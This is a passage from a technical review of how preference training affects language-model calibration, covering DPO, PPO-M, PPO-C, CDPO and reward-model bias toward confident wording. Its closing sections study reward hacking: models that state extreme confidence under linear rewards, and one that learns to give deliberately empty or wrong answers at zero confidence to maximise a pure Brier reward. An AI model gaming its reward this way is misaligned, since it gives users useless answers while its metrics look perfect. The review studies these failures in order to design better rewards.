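| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one number helped all five models on trivia questions but only three of them on SciQ, where most of the improvement came from making the model consider alternatives.

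Better calibration didn't always mean better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. On trivia, Llama-2-70B-Chat's score fell from 0.865 to 0.793 when they measured confidence by a single number the model stated instead of by agreement among its sampled answers.

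Preference training can affect a model's stated confidence less than it sharpens the model's answer probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as separate text. A model can give the same answer 99% of the time and still write "70%" after it. But RLHF can raise stated confidence too.

### Which training stage does the damage?

Newer studies measure models after each stage of training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested models built on Llama-3.1-8B with MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after adding DPO, and 0.252 after adding RLVR. Llama-3-8B, the base model from the previous version, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning therefore probably worsened calibration somewhat, DPO worsened it more, and RLVR barely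 changed it in this case.

A comparison of three Mistral-7B models also suggests that DPO worsens calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version trained with DPO. They expected this because supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, and DPO does not.

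However, a proper loss favours calibration on the training data, which may be very different from the test data. A model can also overfit a small fine-tuning set. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning alone can significantly worsen calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward a probability slightly below 1 for each correct token, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

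A model's outputs don't need RLHF to narrow either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how well base and tuned models produce random answers in given proportions. The base models were already unreliable, and tuning made them worse in all three model families, including a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. A Qwen model did not get worse in this way after trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pre-training. The task measures how well a model can vary its answers, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

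The chat format may explain part of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so the training and the format changed together.

### Preference collapse and further fine-tuning

The earlier example, in which a 3-to-1 preference became odds of 59,049 to 1, is an extreme case of preference collapse. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use this term when a policy favours one answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

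To correct this, they fine-tuned the model again with log loss on the letter of the correct option. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge. The table shows ECE.

| Model | Same collections: no correction | One temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: no correction | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
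|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy on the familiar collections also rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than the results on those collections suggest. On ARC-Challenge, scaling with a single temperature did as well as fine-tuning or better for two of the four models. When Xiao and colleagues computed ECE over the probabilities of all the options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning for all four models on the familiar collections.

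They chose these models because their calibration was notably poor. The official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so the uncorrected figures aren't typical of all chat models.

The paper also examines when a developer can restore calibration without losing accuracy. It defines a target model as the most accurate one that still has an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is "calibratable", meaning that it could in principle reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is "non-calibratable" by definition, since if it could reach zero ECE at that accuracy, it would be the target. Nobody can yet calculate the target's accuracy for a given architecture, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

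When fine-tuning also trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy on the training collections rose from 62% to 83%. But its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler method, even with an extra loss term that grouped questions by confidence and pulled each group's confidence toward its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was probably specific to the training collections.

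This trade-off applies only to fine-tuning, because a correction applied to the scores afterwards can lower ECE without changing any answer.

### The pre-trained model as a reference for the temperature

If a base model is well calibrated and its chat version isn't, the base model can help set the chat model's temperature without labelled answers. Luo and colleagues found that the chat model became underconfident under the obvious method, which is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

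Fitting a temperature to match the chat model's confidence to the base model's goes wrong on questions where the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, while the chat model prefers B. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's confidence in B, but only toward 0.5, so the closest match to 0.3 requires an infinite temperature. Each such question pushes the fitted temperature up. The proposed solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

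The table shows average ECE across the 57 MMLU subjects. The last column gives the results for ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on a small labelled set for each subject.

| Chat model | No correction | Stated confidence | Base model as reference | Labelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.255 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.272 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
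| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The unlabelled method matched the labelled one, but the labelled one had few examples to work with. Some of the remaining error is noise, because MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject on average. The stated-confidence column shows that, for three of the four newer models, asking for a number on multiple-choice questions was no better than reading the option probabilities, which qualifies the 2023 result.

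The reference can be a base model other than the chat model's own. With Gemma-3-12B's base model as the reference, the method lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. With two less well-calibrated base models, the ECE fell to 0.078 and 0.080.

Selecting questions on which the models agree introduces a small bias. Suppose a calibrated base model assigns its answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions, so 70 of its answers are right. A stronger chat model agrees on 80 of the questions, and 66 of those shared answers (83%) are right, but the method still adjusts the chat model's confidence toward 0.7. If the chat model gets 8 of the other 20 right, its overall accuracy is 74%, so its corrected confidence is slightly too low.

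The method also assumes that the base model is calibrated on the new task. It needs this assumption because Afrin and Shihab proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration.

### From option letters to free text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options before it answers. Otherwise the model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of the answer.

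Preference training can affect the probability of an answer and the probabilities of its wordings differently. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 60% of the time, in four wordings with probability 0.15 each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, in a single wording. When c/β = 1, training squares every probability, so the right answer's total becomes 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09 and the wrong answer's becomes 0.16. After rescaling, the right answer falls from 60% to 36%. A temperature of 2 on the probabilities of whole wordings would reverse this exactly. A temperature applied to the totals, or to vote shares that estimate them, could not raise 36% above 50%. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't exactly reverse the effect of training, because the model rescales its probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole text.

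Nakkiran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on free text. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

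The finding from multiple-choice tests also holds for short free-text answers. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case, including the smallest models. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Their explanation starts from log loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favoured answer, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of those answers slightly less likely would reduce the loss, so pre-training should make this change if it is easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss. The adjustment multiplies each text's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales. The formula for the best policy applies the reward in the same way. Preference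 training chooses the factor to increase reward, so it need not preserve the calibration that pre-training reached.

The change is easy to learn only if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. A model can realistically do this when naming a capital city, but not when doing a long calculation, and step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school arithmetic and overconfident on harder problems. A correction that always lowers confidence would therefore worsen calibration on the arithmetic.

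On free text, researchers have studied the loss of calibration more than the methods for repairing it. Xiao and colleagues leave testing repairs on free text to future work. Luo and colleagues tested their method on open questions only through P(True) on TruthfulQA, where it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052. P(True) reduces the problem to a choice between two tokens, so this result doesn't show that the method can correct the probabilities of the answers themselves.

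Wording can also change a tuned model's answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 models on paraphrases of the same questions. The chat version's answers depended more on the paraphrase than the base version's did, so confidence measured on one wording may not hold for another.

Sampling temperature has no reliable effect on how confident a text sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised it to its maximum, and the models still expressed certainty more often than doubt.

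## Do reward models favour confident wording, and does correcting them help?

RLHF can also raise the confidence that a chat model states in its text. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, the policy learns to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this bias in many public reward models and proposed three corrections. All three lower ECE, but there is weaker evidence that they make stated confidence better at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

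The first experiment compared two pairs of public models, each made up of one model from before preference training and one from after. One pair came from Llama 3 8B, trained with PPO, and the other from Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale. Five other datasets showed the same pattern.

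### Identical answers with different confidence

To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. An instruction before the question asked for a rating from 0 to 10.

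The table shows how often five of the reward models preferred one version to the other, leaving out ties.

| Reward model | Chosen over rejected, no confidence given | Chosen with low confidence over rejected with high | High over low, same chosen answer | High over low, same rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 48% | 91% | 82% |
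| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| UltraRM-13b | 68% | 66% | 56% | 55% |

(A DPO model such as Tulu can act as a reward model. Its score for an answer depends on how much more likely it makes that answer than its reference model does.)

Adding one line made ArmoRM pick the worse answer more often than the better one. Each of the 15 reward models in the study preferred high confidence on rejected answers between 55% and 94% of the time (last column). This is the evidence of bias, since preferring high confidence on a chosen answer is reasonable.

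Rejected answers aren't always wrong, though. One in the test gives ordinary advice on cleaning a car, and a confidence of 2 out of 10 would be too low for it. The ideal figure in the last column is therefore somewhat above zero, but 94% is still far too high.

The instruction also affects the preference for high confidence. Without it, ArmoRM preferred high confidence on rejected answers only 53% of the time, and stablelm-2-12b-chat preferred low confidence 61% of the time. Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, which Leng and colleagues later corrected, still preferred high confidence 87% of the time.

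### A preference for certainty or a dislike of doubt?

Comparing high confidence ratings with low ones doesn't show whether reward models reward certainty or penalise doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested wording instead of numbers and included plain statements as a baseline. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements that expressed certainty and −1.86 for statements that expressed doubt. Relative to plain statements, the reward model therefore penalised both certainty and doubt, but doubt more.

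The human preference data showed a similar pattern. Annotators tended to reject expressions of doubt, but they did not generally favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also interprets the reward scores as a sign of bias against uncertainty in human preference data.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the bias persists. Every reward model it tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The paper reduces this bias using a probe that finds a direction separating hedged from direct versions of the same answer. After the correction, the reward models favoured hedging in general, though how strongly varied with their actual uncertainty.

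### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

PPO-M, the first correction from Leng and colleagues, fine-tunes an existing reward model before PPO begins. Each training pair becomes four texts, the chosen and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. If R is the reward model's score, x the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, the loss is the average of

−log σ(R(x, y_c, high) − R(x, y_c, low)) − log σ(R(x, y_r, low) − R(x, y_r, high))

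The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on the chosen answer, and low above high on the rejected one. A reward model that adds 2 points for high confidence on every answer has a loss of 0.127 + 2.127 = 2.25. Removing the bonus gives 1.39, the lowest loss possible when the model's preference for confidence ignores the quality of the answer. Adding 2 points for high confidence on chosen answers and subtracting 2 on rejected ones gives 0.25.

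The training data came from 12 public datasets, with roughly 2,500 pairs from each. Where the datasets gave scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores were far apart, because both answers in a pair can be correct. In mathematics data, for example, two answers can reach the correct result by different routes, and training on such a pair would teach the reward model to favour low confidence on a correct answer.

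Fine-tuning reduced how often Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred high confidence, from 94% to 38% on rejected answers and from 97% to 64% on chosen answers. If the right choice is high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, the share of right choices rose from 52% to 63%. Most of the change was therefore a general move away from high confidence, with a smaller improvement in matching confidence to quality.

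The loss also trains the reward model only to rank high confidence against low confidence, so nothing in it makes 7 out of 10 the best rating for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Suppose the retrained reward model adds 1 point for high confidence on good answers and subtracts 1 on bad ones. If an answer has a 70% chance of being good, high confidence earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the policy should state high confidence. The same is true at 55% or 95%. The training data also has no ratings from 4 to 6. The argument about the loss is an inference from its formula, and the paper doesn't test it.

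### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence line from the policy's response, scores the rest, and then adjusts the score. If r is the score without the confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, then

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

After each batch, the running average becomes 0.1 times the batch's mean score plus 0.9 times the old average. The table shows the reward when m is 1.0.

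| Score without confidence | Stated confidence 0.1 | Stated confidence 0.5 | Stated confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below average. The formula simplifies to

reward = m + 2s(r − m)

so the stated confidence works like the size of a bet that the answer will beat the average.

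PPO-C's average reward is usually highest when the model states a confidence of 0 or 1. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1.5 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.5. The average reward is then 1 + 0.4s, where s is the stated confidence, so the model gets 1.28 for stating 0.7 and 1.40 for stating 1. If the chance of the higher score is 40%, the average reward is 1 − 0.2s, and the best confidence to state is 0. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages these extremes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for rewarding both accuracy and honest confidence. As s increases, the reward for a right answer must rise and the reward for a wrong answer must fall, with the two rates in the ratio (1 − s) to s. PPO-C doesn't meet this condition because its reward changes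 at the same rate for every value of s.

The formula has two other weaknesses. A response with a stated confidence of 0 always earns m, so improving the answer brings no extra reward. And m is an average over prompts, although Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. If the reward model scores every answer to one prompt above m, PPO-C rewards high confidence on all of them, including the wrong ones.

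### What happened to ECE, AUROC and accuracy

Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence rating. Plain PPO used the same prompts without these requests.

The table gives ECE, AUROC and accuracy, in that order, for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out any reasoning. "Supervised" is the model before PPO.

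| Dataset | Supervised | Plain PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 / 0.59 / 72% | 0.173 / 0.58 / 76% | 0.121 / 0.56 / 77% | 0.046 / 0.58 / 77% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 / 0.61 / 87% | 0.068 / 0.65 / 91% | 0.027 / 0.61 / 90% | 0.032 / 0.59 / 91% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 / 0.55 / 41% | 0.425 / 0.54 / 47% | 0.399 / 0.58 / 47% | 0.349 / 0.49 / 45% |
| Professional exams | 0.431 / 0.52 / 48% | 0.408 / 0.49 / 50% | 0.385 / 0.49 / 50% | 0.332 / 0.53 / 48% |
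| Object counting | 0.505 / 0.52 / 48% | 0.508 / 0.50 / 49% | 0.479 / 0.52 / 51% | 0.441 / 0.53 / 51% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.861 / 0.52 / 12% | 0.884 / 0.50 / 11% | 0.839 / 0.57 / 12% | 0.803 / 0.53 / 10% |

PPO-C had a lower ECE than plain PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 23. The comparisons covered two models, six datasets, and answers with and without reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same.

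On GSM8K, ECE remained above 0.80 with every method. The models had to answer multi-step problems without working through them first, and they were nearly always wrong but still very confident. When Llama3-8B could reason first, its accuracy was 74% with plain PPO, 77% with PPO-M and 76% with PPO-C, and its ECE fell to 0.257, 0.191 and 0.155 respectively.

The next table shows ECE, AUROC and accuracy averaged over the six datasets. It also shows scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical requests). Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

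| Model and method | Direct answers | With reasoning | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, supervised | 0.43 / 0.55 / 51% | 0.35 / 0.57 / 58% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama3-8B, plain PPO | 0.41 / 0.55 / 54% | 0.30 / 0.58 / 64% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO with confidence requests | 0.46 / 0.51 / 54% | 0.35 / 0.54 / 64% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-M | 0.37 / 0.56 / 54% | 0.26 / 0.57 / 66% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
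| Llama3-8B, PPO-C | 0.33 / 0.54 / 54% | 0.21 / 0.58 / 66% | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 0.40 / 0.55 / 55% | 0.34 / 0.57 / 62% | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B, plain PPO | 0.40 / 0.54 / 56% | 0.34 / 0.56 / 63% | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO with confidence requests | 0.41 / 0.54 / 55% | 0.33 / 0.55 / 64% | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 0.33 / 0.52 / 56% | 0.27 / 0.60 / 63% | 7.95 | 9.9 |
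| Mistral-7B, PPO-C | 0.35 / 0.54 / 55% | 0.30 / 0.60 / 64% | 7.92 | 11.4 |

PPO-M and PPO-C kept most of plain PPO's improvement in chat quality. Their scores were within 0.13 points of plain PPO's on MT-Bench and within 0.9 points on Arena-Hard.

### Does the reward model's bias cause the overconfidence?

The paper's results for plain PPO are mixed, although it describes the method as worsening calibration. In 13 of the 24 comparisons, plain PPO had a lower ECE than the supervised model it started from, and nine of those 13 were for Llama3-8B.

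Confidence can rise while ECE falls, if accuracy rises faster. On GSM8K with reasoning, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so mean confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The model may well have become more confident, as the first comparison suggested, while its calibration improved.

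Plain PPO is also a poor test of the proposed cause. Its training prompts never asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model would seldom have had one to score. Any effect on later ratings would have to be indirect, perhaps through a general preference for assertive wording.

PPO with confidence requests is a better test because the uncorrected reward model scores the ratings. For Llama3-8B, adding the requests raised average ECE by 0.05 both with and without reasoning, and lowered AUROC by 0.04. This is the paper's best evidence that a biased reward model can train a policy to overstate its confidence. For Mistral-7B, however, average ECE changed by only about 0.01 in either direction.

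### How much of the gain is a general lowering of confidence?

A model that is overconfident throughout can lower its ECE by rating every answer slightly lower, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

The published results suggest that something like this happened with PPO-M and PPO-C. Average AUROC stayed between 0.52 and 0.60. AUROC was higher than with plain PPO in 13 of 24 cases for PPO-M and 16 of 24 for PPO-C, not much more than the 12 expected if rises and falls were equally likely. For Mistral-7B answering directly, PPO-M lowered average ECE from 0.40 to 0.33, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.52. With reasoning, PPO-M raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.60, so a general lowering of confidence doesn't explain everything.

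If we again assume overconfidence in every bin, we can estimate mean confidence by adding ECE to accuracy. For Llama3-8B answering directly, PPO-C lowered mean confidence by about 12 points on CommonsenseQA, to about 82%, and by about 9 points on GSM8K, to about 91%. The model was right 77% of the time on CommonsenseQA but only 10% of the time on GSM8K. If it had learned to recognise its mistakes, its confidence should have fallen much further on GSM8K.

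The paper's plots of the ratings fit this explanation. PPO-M moved the distribution slightly toward lower ratings, and on TruthfulQA the most favoured rating changed from 10 to 9.

PPO-C's running average may also lower confidence overall. If about half of all answers score below the average, PPO-C discourages high confidence on that half, even if nearly all the answers are right. To see what the average contributed, Leng and colleagues fixed it at its starting value. ECE on CommonsenseQA then rose from 0.046 to 0.225, worse than plain PPO's 0.173. This is probably because scores rise during training, so most answers eventually beat a fixed average and earn more reward for high confidence.

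Lowering a model's confidence in general is still useful when the model is overconfident everywhere. But temperature scaling can do much the same for ratings below 10 without retraining the model. It does require some answers labelled for correctness, which PPO-M and PPO-C do not.

### CDPO: the version for DPO

CDPO applies the idea behind PPO-M to DPO. A DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward for each response,

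r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. CDPO adds two confidence comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss, so the loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) − w × [log σ(r(x′, y_c, high) − r(x′, y_c, low)) + log σ(r(x′, y_r, low) − r(x′, y_r, high))]

Here x′ is the prompt with a request for a confidence rating, and w is the weight of the new comparisons. The first term still trains the policy to prefer the chosen answer.

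Each confidence comparison uses the same answer twice, so the answer's probability cancels, leaving only the probability of the rating given that answer. The two new terms therefore train the policy directly on which rating to write after a given answer. In PPO, the policy has to learn this by trying different ratings and receiving different rewards.

Leng and colleagues started from models already trained with DPO. As a control, they gave those models additional ordinary DPO training on the same pairs, without the confidence comparisons. The table again averages ECE, AUROC and accuracy over the six datasets. The Llama3-8B models differ from those in the PPO experiments.

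| Model and method | Direct answers | With reasoning | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.40 / 0.55 / 56% | 0.33 / 0.56 / 64% | 7.83 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B, more DPO | 0.32 / 0.54 / 56% | 0.24 / 0.61 / 66% | 7.83 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CDPO | 0.26 / 0.61 / 56% | 0.18 / 0.66 / 65% | 7.85 | 15.9 |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 0.50 / 0.53 / 49% | 0.35 / 0.58 / 61% | 7.67 | 15.9 |
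| Llama3-8B, more DPO | 0.49 / 0.54 / 49% | 0.35 / 0.58 / 60% | 7.52 | 15.2 |
| Llama3-8B, CDPO | 0.33 / 0.58 / 50% | 0.26 / 0.63 / 59% | 7.68 | 14.7 |

CDPO has the strongest evidence of better discrimination. Its AUROC was higher than the original DPO model's in all 24 comparisons and higher than the control's in 21. Its average AUROC of 0.66 is still modest, but uniformly lowering confidence could not have produced the increase.

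Part of Mistral-7B's improvement came from the extra data, since further training with ordinary DPO also lowered its ECE. CDPO didn't always produce a better-calibrated model than this control. On SciQ, Mistral-7B's ECE when answering directly was 0.015 after further DPO and 0.097 after CDPO, perhaps because CDPO lowered its confidence too far. For Llama3-8B, CDPO slightly reduced accuracy with reasoning and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.2 points.

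### Sensitivity to the training choices

The multiplier of 2 in PPO-C's formula improves calibration but lowers chat scores. When the multiplier was raised from 0.5 to 2, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.046, its MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87 and its Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7. The weaker incentive to improve low-confidence answers might explain some of the drop in chat scores, although MT-Bench differences this small could also be noise.

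Asking for confidence in more of the PPO-M training prompts didn't consistently improve calibration. When the share of single-turn prompts that asked for it rose from 25% to 100%, ECE fell on some datasets and rose on others, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.74. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating the same instruction makes the training prompts less varied.

Combining PPO-M and PPO-C also failed to improve calibration. For direct answers, average ECE was 0.44, worse than plain PPO's 0.41. The paper's explanation is that PPO-M trains the reward model on responses that include a confidence rating, but PPO-C removes the rating before scoring.

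PPO-M's loss never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so the retrained reward model might forget which is better. On RewardBench, this didn't happen. It preferred the chosen answer 82% of the time, compared with 83% before. Adding the ordinary preference loss as a safeguard made calibration worse. (In the appendix table for this comparison, the results listed for PPO-M are identical to those listed elsewhere for a variant of PPO-C. But the combined loss also gives a higher ECE than the main PPO-M results on all six datasets.)

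### An independent test

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO-M and PPO-C with other methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no further training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
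| Logarithmic-score reward (their method) | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

PPO-M improved ECE slightly and PPO-C didn't improve it. Both had lower AUROC and accuracy than the model without further training. These results support the suspicion that the two methods do little for discrimination, and suggest that the improvement in calibration may not carry over to other settings.

The comparison doesn't include plain PPO, so it can't isolate the effect of correcting the reward. Leng and colleagues didn't see the loss of accuracy, so the starting model or the training may have differed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also describe both methods as fine-tuning the reward model, which is true only of PPO-M. Leng and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

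The logarithmic-score method trained on TriviaQA itself and used the correct answers to set each reward, while PPO-M and PPO-C were designed to work from preference data alone. Neither PPO-M's comparisons nor PPO-C's linear adjustment is a proper scoring rule, although Wang and colleagues list *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* among methods that use one as the reward. The logarithmic-score method's use of a proper scoring rule and correct answers may account for much of the gap in the table.

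## Can a reward make a model state its confidence accurately?

A reward can make stating confidence accurately the model's best strategy, but only if it also gives enough weight to correct answers. Otherwise, the model can improve its calibration by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. Models trained with a reward that balanced calibration and correctness kept their accuracy and became much better calibrated, although their errors on unfamiliar tasks stayed large.

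### Correct-or-incorrect rewards favour guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given answer, the model receives the same reward whether it states 99% or 10% confidence. Replying "I don't know" also receives 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

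Kalai and colleagues connect this incentive to hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). As Tan and colleagues describe their proposal, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

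This is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 if t is 0.5, 3 if t is 0.75, and 9 if t is 0.9. The penalty of 9 matches the earlier publishing example, which also had a threshold of 0.9.

The rule encourages a model to abstain when it should, but doesn't require it to state its confidence as a number. To earn the highest possible reward, the model only has to distinguish whether p is above or below t.

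### A reward that favours full confidence

Adding a confidence term to the reward can make things worse if the term is badly written. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter verifier that checks whether a source document supports a claim. Besides its verdict, the verifier lists the evidence, explains its reasoning and states a confidence c. One part of its reward adds 0.15c when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10c when it is wrong. On average this part earns

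0.15cp − 0.10c(1 − p) = c(0.25p − 0.10)

If p is above 0.4, the average reward rises with c, so the verifier maximizes it by always stating a confidence of 1. If p is below 0.4, the verifier maximizes it by always stating 0. On the paper's main test, the verifier was right about 70% of the time. For a verdict with that chance of being right, stating the accurate confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.053, while stating 1 earns 0.075.

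The term is equivalent to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.4, except that the model chooses how much to bet. Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal amounts by arguing that a confident mistake does more harm in safety-critical use than a confident right answer does good. By that argument, the penalty should be larger than the bonus, but here it is smaller. Swapping the two would raise the break-even point to 60%, but the best confidence to state would still be either 0 or 1. PPO-C has the same flaw because its reward is also linear in the stated confidence.

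### A pure calibration reward favours wrong answers

The Brier score avoids this problem because it is a proper scoring rule. If the reward is −(c − outcome)², where c is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 or 0, the model's expected reward on any given answer is highest when it states the true probability.

But the model also chooses the answer. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right and it honestly states 0.6, it earns on average

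0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24

If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest reward available. An honest attempt with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns −p(1 − p) on average. Even an attempt with a 95% chance of being right therefore earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer.

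Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the pure Brier reward to a model that RLVR had brought to 63% accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible values, even though its answers were useless. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on four datasets with the pure Brier reward and with the pure logarithmic score, and its accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

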